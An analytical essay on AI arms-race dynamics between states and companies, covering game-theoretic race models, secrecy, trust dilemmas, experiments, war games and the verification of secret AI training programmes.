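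But Glover conceded that these effects won't always be large enough. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Glover also thought that people who refuse in order to avoid doing wrong themselves may be leaving others to suffer the consequences. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to kill twenty prisoners but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Glover thought we could admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think he had made the wrong decision.

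The two philosophers disagree about a case in which others would do all the work that a person refuses to do. A defender of integrity can tell an AI engineer to refuse even then, while a consequentialist will ask what the refusal changes. An engineer who refuses on grounds of integrity may be acting well, but that alone is not evidence that the world has become safer.

### Many small contributions

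Thousands of people work on frontier AI, and most of them could say that their own part is negligible. Glover answered a similar excuse with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so when they come back, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's plate of a hundred beans. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as before.

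Glover concluded that someone who causes a small share of a large harm is still responsible for that share. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage, which is equivalent to one lunch.

Some harms happen all at once when a threshold is passed, much as a candidate wins an election by getting enough votes. Kagan (2011) describes the resulting puzzle, in which many people's acts together have a bad result but no single act seems to make any difference. One way to handle it is to consider each person's chance of triggering the harm. Suppose a dangerous ability appears only after enough research has accumulated, and each of 100 researchers is equally likely to make the contribution that tips the balance. Each then has a 1% chance of causing the whole harm, so the expected harm from each researcher is again a hundredth of the total.

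None of this refutes the claim that someone else will do the work. A bandit who stays at home saves the villagers a hundred beans only if nobody joins the raid in his place. A researcher who refuses therefore needs to know how much of his work others would do instead.

### How much a refusal removes

Suppose a developer would contribute 10 units of progress towards a dangerous system, and others would replace 80% of whatever it withheld. Its refusal would reduce total progress by 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 units, so refusing would not be futile, even though others would replace most of the withheld work.

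The result changes if the replacements come late or are less careful. We can compare the cases roughly by counting one unit of danger for each year that each unit of progress exists, over five years. If the developer takes part, the total is 10 × 5 = 50. The numbers in the table are invented and only show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| What others do after the refusal | Danger without the refusal | Danger with it |
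|---|---|---|
| Replace 80% at once, with equal care | 50 | 40 |
| Replace 80% a year late, with equal care | 50 | 32 |
| Replace 80% at once, but each unit is 1.5 times as dangerous | 50 | 60 |
| Replace 80% a year late, and each unit is 1.5 times as dangerous | 50 | 48 |
| A second developer of the same size also refuses, and the rest replace only 60% | 100 | 60 |

A year's delay nearly doubles the benefit of refusing. Careless replacements can turn that benefit into a loss, which happens with these numbers if they come at once and are more than 1.25 times as dangerous. When they are both late and careless, the result depends on the period counted. The fourth row shows 50 against 48 over five years, but over ten years it would be 100 against 108, so refusing would do harm. The calculation leaves out any benefit from what people do with the extra year, which they could spend on safety research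 or on a treaty.

In the last row, the second refusal removes another 10 units and also rules out a company that might have replaced the first one's work.

Nobody has measured the replacement rate for frontier AI. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's Claude in about seven months, which suggests a high rate for supplying models that companies have already built. The rate may be much lower for the research behind new models. The law professors Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but competitors learned from its release in September 2024 that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. If rivals learn this much from a leader, its refusal could remove more than its own 10 units.

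A developer who hears that "someone else will build it" should therefore ask when the other builder would finish and how dangerous its version would be. A secret government laboratory could plausibly take much longer, because no government is known to have as much computing power as the leading companies. The danger is harder to compare, because a secret laboratory would have fewer outside evaluators but wouldn't sell its model to the public, which would make the model harder for criminals to misuse.

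### The case for building first

Supporters of racing answer that a rival would build powerful AI soon, and that its version would be much worse to live under. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a 2024 essay series. He predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

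*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument for racing before criticising it. The argument starts from the premises that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over everyone else. A country's security would then depend on who controls AGI first. The last premise is that some other country is already racing or probably will. The claim about decisive advantage becomes more plausible if AI can do AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow quickly as each system helped to build a better one.

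Who wins matters because a government with such an advantage might keep it for good. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. If he is right, losing to a dictatorship would be worse than most mistakes a democracy could make, since voters could still correct those mistakes.

Racing might even make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A country a year ahead can stop for six months to make its systems safe and still be in front, but a country a week ahead can't. He also wanted Washington to use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, on the racers' behalf, that safety researchers may need powerful models, both to study and as assistants, so a slowdown would slow their work as well.

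In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch make a case for racing that doesn't depend on superintelligence. They wrote the article for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, when GPT-4 was the leading model. They distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, from an indefinite one, which has no finish line and in which positions matter throughout. Their example of an indefinite race is the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. They think AI is also an indefinite race, so even a brief Chinese lead could be dangerous.

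One reason is economic. Prasad and Welch argue that the Allies won the Second World War largely because they could outproduce the Axis, and that American factories could switch to tanks and aircraft only because the country already had a large civilian industry. If AI made China's economy grow much faster than America's, the military balance would eventually shift toward China. They also worry that if Xi Jinping thought China had caught up but might soon fall behind again, he could decide to attack Taiwan while he had the chance.

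### When the AI could be the winner

In a 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the technology's risks, rejected the comparison between AI development and an arms race. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case everyone loses by rushing.

She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. Whether he should run depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it would be to come second, how much a second runner adds to the danger, and how the others would react.

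The best reply to Grace's argument is that Bob may already be running. If he is going to break the ice anyway, standing still saves nobody, and a more careful runner who got ahead might at least slow down near the dangerous part. Aschenbrenner's plan is roughly to be that runner. So Grace's argument is strongest if any laboratory could lose control of its AI, and weaker if the main danger is a hostile government that keeps control of its AI.

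Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A close race would make this harder for any government. In May, the Pentagon estimated that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China, so a year's pause by Americans alone would use up the whole lead.

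Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether racing helps safety researchers. They point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Defenders of racing can reply that better models do more research each month. But a company in a race has a strong reason to use those models to build the next system instead, and governments can't pass laws or negotiate treaties twice as fast because the models have improved.

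### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson agree with Prasad and Welch that AI has no finish line, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a lead brings only temporary rewards because rivals catch up. A country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think anyone who wants the United States to "win" in this sense should say so openly.

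Some technological leads have lasted for decades, though. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. They argue that those leads depend on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy, whereas knowledge about AI spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, and the models themselves. Their argument is persuasive about methods but less so about computing power, which still depends on chips and factories.

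A lead could also last if AI systems improved themselves so fast that nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this process, and they expect competitors to begin it soon afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage might require a very large gap. A system at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival could keep the gap small by stealing the model or sabotaging the leader's data centres. Better security could prevent some of this theft and sabotage. They accept that the question is open and conclude only that such an advantage is less likely than racers assume.

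Prasad and Welch's own distinction weakens the case for racing regardless of the risks. In an indefinite race, as they define it, a country that falls behind can recover. A slowdown would then be a risk to weigh rather than a permanent defeat. They would answer that a short period of weakness is enough to invite an attack. But their argument about timing also applies to American leads. One of their examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse. If Xi believed that an American laboratory was about to gain a permanent advantage, he too might conclude that he had to attack before it was too late.

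### What the payoffs imply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to compare racing with holding back. The numbers below are one country's payoffs. Where two numbers appear together, the first is how they think supporters of racing see the situation, and the second is their own estimate. They stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
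| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to both countries racing, because that adds danger, and to one country racing alone, because it might not gain a decisive advantage.

These changes don't make restraint the better choice by themselves. With the new numbers, racing is just as good as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and still better if the rival races (1 against 0). This case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

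Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of holding back if we do, but only a 30% chance if we race. Restraint is then worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and racing 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. If our restraint raised the chance only from 30% to 50%, restraint would be worth 1.5, and racing would be slightly better. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much Washington and Beijing influence each other.

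Cooperation would also bring benefits such as shared safety research. If these raised the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 4, the situation would become a trust dilemma, and restraint would be better whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back, even if we had no influence on its choice.

Defenders of racing can object that a responsible government has to plan for a rival that will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do in that case, because they don't think any rival is certain to race. But they note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If joint racing were likely enough to cause extinction, its payoff would fall below 0, and restraint would be better even against a rival that was certain to race.

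Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider whether threats could stop such a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but might also start a war, for instance if one country bombed a data centre because it wrongly believed the other was training a powerful system there.

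### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Claiming that a rival will build a system can make the rival more likely to build it. Arbel and Tokson describe talk of an AI race as a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true through the actions it inspires. American officials say that China is racing, so they spend more on AI. Chinese officials see that spending as a threat and increase their own, which Americans take as proof that China is racing.

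In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Some of this evidence has since weakened. For example, the Pentagon's request for its own AI supercomputers looks more like preparation for a race.

A sceptic could reply that governments respond to what their rivals can do, not to slogans. Sakharov doubted that American restraint would have stopped Stalin, and China has its own economic reasons to want better AI. These are good reasons not to blame a race on speeches alone. But officials use such speeches to justify budgets and restrictions, which a rival can see. Even a mistaken belief about the other side can speed up a programme, as it did with the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

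Glover described how a small political party can lose support because voters think it can't win, which makes it even less likely to win. He called such processes spirals, and something similar can happen inside companies. An engineer who is sure that refusing is pointless will stay in the job and be available to replace a colleague who refuses. If enough engineers think this way, the replacement rate really will be close to 100%. Refusals can spread in the same way, but Glover warned that we usually can't tell in advance how many people it takes to start a spiral, or how fast it will grow.

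Some people also gain from the belief. Grace pointed out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most of us, but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money. Talk of an arms race makes their private contest sound like a public necessity. Their interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but they may still be right that a rival would build it.

Politicians can warn about a rival without presenting the outcome as fixed. When they say "China will build it whatever we do," they give Beijing no reason to hold back and tell Americans that there is nothing to negotiate. They could be just as wary of China by saying "China will build it unless both sides agree to stop," which leaves both governments the option of negotiating.

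## How does secrecy change a race?

A country can hide how capable its AI is, or that it is working on AI at all. Hidden capability can make a race either safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth. The possibility of a hidden programme is more clearly harmful, because a country that can't rule one out may race even when its rival is holding back.

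Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, which show what follows from a set of assumptions but not whether those assumptions are true of the United States and China.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

Several later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, designed for a race to build the first powerful AI. A journal version followed in 2016. The race works like this:

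1. Each team has a capability, c, which can lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every level equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

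Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 cuts its safety to 0.2 and scores 0.4. The weaker team wins, and the chance of a disaster is 80%.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each losing team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

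The maximum capability, μ, determines how much it helps a team to skip precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score. That is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 5, but if they range only from 0 to 0.5, a team that takes no precautions can beat a much more capable one.

### What the teams know about each other

For three levels of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if every team responded as well as possible to the others.

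**Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case the cut has only added to the risk, at an average cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

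s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1

The chance of a disaster is 1 − s.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses:

s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1

Strong teams can take precautions and still probably win, while weak teams take more risks. The winner is therefore likely to be reckless only if all the teams are weak. The chance of a disaster is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] when μ is higher.

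**Everyone knows everyone's capability.** Now only the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second-best matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is what winning would then be worth to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford precautions up to the point where the two are equal:

s = Δ/e, up to 1

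With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. The overall chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is below e. When μ is higher, the chance is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster risk if nobody knows anything | If each knows its own capability | If everyone knows everything |
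|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues called the teams' knowledge an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm. In the first and third rows, keeping capabilities secret from rivals also makes the race safer. In the second row, secrecy makes it more dangerous, because capability matters less there and a weak team that can't see its rival takes large risks.

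Complete ignorance is hard to achieve, though. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That fits today's companies less well, since they constantly test their AI systems and publish many of the results. The realistic choice is between keeping capabilities secret and revealing them, and the race model doesn't show that either is better in general.

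Adding a team usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With a maximum capability of 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies another method, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing matters less to a company if the winner has to share the prize. Suppose companies with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to good causes, and each values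 a dollar spent on those causes as much as 80 cents of its own. Their effective enmity falls to 0.56, and a leader with a gap of 0.25 raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.45. But the pledge in this design takes effect only if every competitor signs it, and a secret military laboratory could hardly do so.

### When a lead doesn't guarantee victory

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) included in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If a state's score is ahead by L, its chance of winning is:

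1/[1 + exp(−mL)]

Here exp is the exponential function, and m is what they call the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, luck alone decides the winner. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. In a more decisive race, a state gains more by cutting corners, so the danger generally rises with m.

Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated that, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, secrecy about capabilities made the race safer when decisiveness (m) was above about 6 and more dangerous when it was lower.

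Two states that know they are almost level will both cut corners if a tiny lead is enough to win. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains them little, and they quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival's progress reacts much less to this change, because it assumes it is probably behind and keeps taking risks.

Secrecy doesn't always change the risk much. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe a race that the leader always wins. With the same enmity and maximum capability, they give a risk of about 49% under either secrecy or openness.

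Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works. By that reasoning, m would be high for a company training a larger version of its last model and low for one looking for a new method. If AI development becomes more predictable as it nears superintelligence, revealing capabilities could help now but do harm later.

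The losing state's precautions may matter too, because a laboratory can have an accident without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes both states less careful, since each state's precautions slow only itself but the benefit is shared with its rival. In the version of their model where neither state knows its own capability, with an enmity of 0.9, states choose 55% as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count (as long as they would have chosen less than full safety anyway). The case where both sides' precautions count is probably closer to the danger of losing control of AI, since a secret laboratory in second place could also cause that.

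### Secrecy in past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases:

- **The missile gap.** In their account, Khrushchev hoped that his boasts would make the Americans give up. But he hid the real number of missiles, and the Americans built theirs faster instead.
- **The space race.** President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Everyone could see the launch, and the two countries were close. The United States put a satellite into orbit four months later.
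- **South Africa's nuclear weapons.** South Africa worked on them in secret from 1971 and assembled its first in 1979. Other countries suspected something but didn't know how far it had got, and no rival raced to match it.
- **The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Most countries know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept peaceful nuclear technology instead of racing.

So secrecy encouraged a race in the first case and may have prevented one in the third. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they don't test the model, since its designers chose them to illustrate it. The missile gap also doesn't quite fit the model, because Khrushchev actively deceived the United States, while the states in the model are only uncertain about each other.

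Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a pact that gives a country that is behind an alternative to racing. That country gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A country that is catching up in secret undermines such a pact, because the leader may be sharing its discoveries without getting the promised restraint.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also finds that the weaker side doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker side isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same research found that a larger gap between the rivals reduces the risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. A large American lead could therefore make a very hostile rival more reckless.

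### A rival that may not exist

In both of the main models, every racer knows how many rivals it has, and only the racers' capabilities are secret. But people who warn about secret military AI often mean a programme whose existence is uncertain.

The simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which nobody knows any team's capability, can be extended to cover this. Suppose each of two possible teams thinks there is a probability q that the other exists. Cutting corners helps only if the rival is real, so the gain has to be multiplied by q. The cost is higher than before, because a team that turns out to be alone is certain to win. The safety level becomes:

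s = μ(1 − q/2)/(qe), up to 1

With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, a team that is certain it has a rival accepts a 50% risk of disaster. If it thinks a rival is 80% likely, it accepts a 25% risk. If it puts the chance at two-thirds or less, it takes no risk. The exact numbers mean little, but they show that a team could cause a disaster even when it has no rival, and that suspecting a rival does not necessarily make a team reckless.

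The models also leave out agreements, so each team chooses its own precautions and can't promise anything to the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each state can then make its restraint depend on what it sees the other side do. Secrecy could therefore make each side a little more careful during a race but also make the race much harder to stop.

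### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that both sides should want to stop. They start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

They then argue that racing would be extremely dangerous if these assumptions were true. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. The winning country could lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over everyone else, which could end the country's democracy.

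A government that believed all this would be in a trust dilemma. It would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone, and would race only because it expected its rival to. In one of their examples, the United States believes that its own project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome just as bad. It therefore goes ahead, but would stop if it were confident that China had stopped too.

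The numbers below are invented to show how such a dilemma works, and give one country's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival races. Holding back is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, or 3 − p. Holding back is at least as good when:

4 − 4p ≥ 3 − p, which means p ≤ 1/3

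If the country thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is racing, it should hold back, because the expected payoff is 3.2 for holding back and 2.8 for racing. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it should race, because the expected payoff is then 2 for holding back and 2.5 for racing.

Suspicion of a secret programme can cause a race even if no such programme exists. Suppose both countries are holding back, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is secretly racing. Both then start to race, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Defenders of the argument from secret military AI can say that a responsible government has no choice if it can't bring its estimate below a third. Critics can reply that the government should then try to find out more, since the mistake leaves both countries worse off.

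The limit of one-third depends on how bad it is for both countries to race. If mutual racing is worth r and the other payoffs stay the same, the limit is 1/(1 + r). It rises to a half when r is 1, and when r is 0 holding back is never worse than racing. The more dangerous a race is for both sides, the less certain each has to be about the other before it can safely hold back, and Katzke and Futerman rely on this relationship.

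### What it is worth to catch a secret racer

Now suppose that the country holding back has a probability d of discovering a secret racer in time to catch up. Its payoff against a racer is then 2 if it discovers the programme and 0 if it doesn't, or 2d on average. Holding back is at least as good as racing when:

4(1 − p) + 2dp ≥ 3 − p, which means p ≤ 1/(3 − 2d)

| Chance of catching a secret racer in time | Highest chance of racing at which restraint still pays |
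|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 83% |

A government that thinks there is a 40% chance its rival has a secret programme should therefore race if it has no way of detecting one, but hold back if it would detect one 50% of the time. Katzke and Futerman stress that verification doesn't have to be perfect. They also think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide because of its size, though the actual chances of detection are a separate question.

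The calculation assumes that the discovery comes in time. Discovering a finished system would be too late, and if AI could improve itself quickly, even a few months' warning might not be enough. The calculation also assumes that the two countries return to an ordinary race after the discovery, but if Katzke and Futerman are right about the danger of war, the discovery might lead to an attack instead.

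Katzke and Futerman describe a related problem for a country that races in secret. If its rival's spies can get in, the rival can steal the research and keep up. If they can't, the rival may feel so threatened that it attacks. The country could avoid this by hiding how far it had got, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any country could.

One drawback of inspections is that they can reveal other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that this is the main reason arms control is rare. An inspector has to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that the country becomes easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is probably too hard to solve for AI in general, because armies and civilians use the same systems everywhere. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, which would need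 unusually large data centres and wouldn't yet be part of ordinary military work. Their case for restraint therefore doesn't extend to most of the AI that armed forces use today.

### If racing alone pays best

The result changes if a country would rather race alone than have both sides hold back. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does (5 against 4 if it holds back, 2 against 0 if it races), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Even complete trust doesn't help, because a country that was sure its rival would hold back would still race.

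Detection can still help, because it reduces the expected gain from cheating. If a lone racer is caught with probability d and ends up in an ordinary race, its average payoff is 5 − 3d, which is less than 4 when d is above one-third. If each side has a 50% chance of catching the other, the average payoff from racing alone is only 3.5, and the game becomes a trust dilemma again. Restraint is then at least as good as racing, as long as the chance that the rival races is at most one-third.

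The two sides of the debate thus disagree about what a lone winner would get. Katzke and Futerman think that even the winner would face war, loss of control or tyranny. A politician who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" presumably ranks racing alone first. Leaders' behaviour depends on what they believe, and Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders understand the dangers. If one leader doesn't, the other can't safely treat the situation as a trust dilemma.

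### How people behave in an AI race

Some of the same researchers had modelled a race before testing how people behave in one. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, simulates players who choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe players work faster by a factor of k (s in the original), but they risk a setback that makes them lose everything. Players copy whichever behaviour seems more successful.

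In a short race for a very large prize, where unsafe work is k times as fast as safe work, everyone is better off if all play safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/k. But safe behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3k). When k is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. At risks between these limits, players keep choosing the unsafe option although they would all do better by playing safe.

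Han and colleagues also included a chance that others would discover unsafe play, in which case the player would lose that round's income. In a long race, this can discourage players from taking risks. In a short race, it doesn't change the two limits, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. If they are right, exposing a secret racer won't stop it unless exposure threatens the prize.

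In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested similar ideas on real people. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each played a company competing with one other player. In every round, players moved forward one step if they chose "safe" or 1.5 steps if they chose "unsafe", which also usually earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got a prize of 100 units, worth £2.

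A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe would earn about 61 on average if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%.

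Players chose unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. They had also expected unsafe choices to track people's general willingness to take risks, but their measure of it, a separate gambling task, didn't predict those choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe more often, about 64% of the time.

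The more interesting findings are less certain because they come from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one statistical model, an opponent's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds. In another, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, but only when both players had chosen the safe one in the previous round. This effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. A simpler analysis showed no sign that leaders played more safely, perhaps because players could get ahead only by choosing the unsafe option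 more often than their opponents.

The experiment provides little evidence about secrecy, because players saw their opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk. In a secret race, they couldn't have copied an unsafe move they didn't see, but they might have assumed their opponent had made one and done the same. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hurts everyone. People playing for a few pounds may behave very differently from governments.

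An experiment could test both kinds of secrecy at once by hiding the opponent's moves from half the pairs and telling some players that they might have no opponent. In a disaster, both players would lose everything.

### War games

War games let players do things the models leave out, such as spy, bargain and attack. The best-documented one on AI races is Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that researchers first developed in 2018 to explore how AI might progress and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher and colleagues held structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned from running it.

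Katzke and Futerman point out that players in these games regularly went to war with the leader when their own countries were falling behind. The facilitators thought such players would feel justified because, without an agreement about what the winner would do, they could see its AI as a threat to their existence. This supports the worry that a country might react violently if it discovered a rival's secret project. It also shows a gap in the race models, which assume that the loser accepts the result.

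Such games are poor evidence of how often governments would start secret projects. We have only three facilitators' impressions, and even an exact count would depend on the rules. More players will start secret projects if the rules make them useful, hard to discover and need few resources. The same is true of exercises run by organisations such as RAND. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble and lose, and a game meant to warn people about AI may lead them to expect a crisis.

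A game can still reveal a reaction that planners hadn't considered. If players keep attacking a country they suspect of hiding a project, for example, negotiators have a reason to agree in advance on what each side will do when it suspects the other of cheating.

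## Could a secret AI programme be detected?

A secret training run the size of Grok 4's would take roughly 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts of power, so a foreign government would have a fair chance of noticing it. It would be much less likely to notice an army fine-tuning an existing model or running one on a classified network.

The odds of detection also depend on whether the two governments have agreed to limit AI. Without an agreement, a government has to watch from outside, with satellites, spies and public sources. Under an agreement, the two sides can also admit inspectors to data centres, keep registers of chips and interview each other's researchers. Most published research is about checking compliance with such agreements, which specialists call verification.

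Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the owners of known data centres use them as they claim, and that nobody has a large undeclared data centre. A secret programme could run in either kind. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

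### Buildings and electricity

Satellites can already photograph new data centres, chip factories and power lines, but the pictures show little of what is inside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Even telling a data centre from another industrial building may be difficult, though the cooling equipment could help. They think a search for buildings might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal it.

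Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. Inspectors can use the images to decide where to look. The images also make secrecy harder, because a government that wants to hide a building has to involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but not what the chips are running. They could find out through "compute accounting", in which the owner declares every job the chips have run and inspectors repeat a random sample of them on computers that both sides trust. Inspectors also use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total, then look for work beyond the declared jobs.

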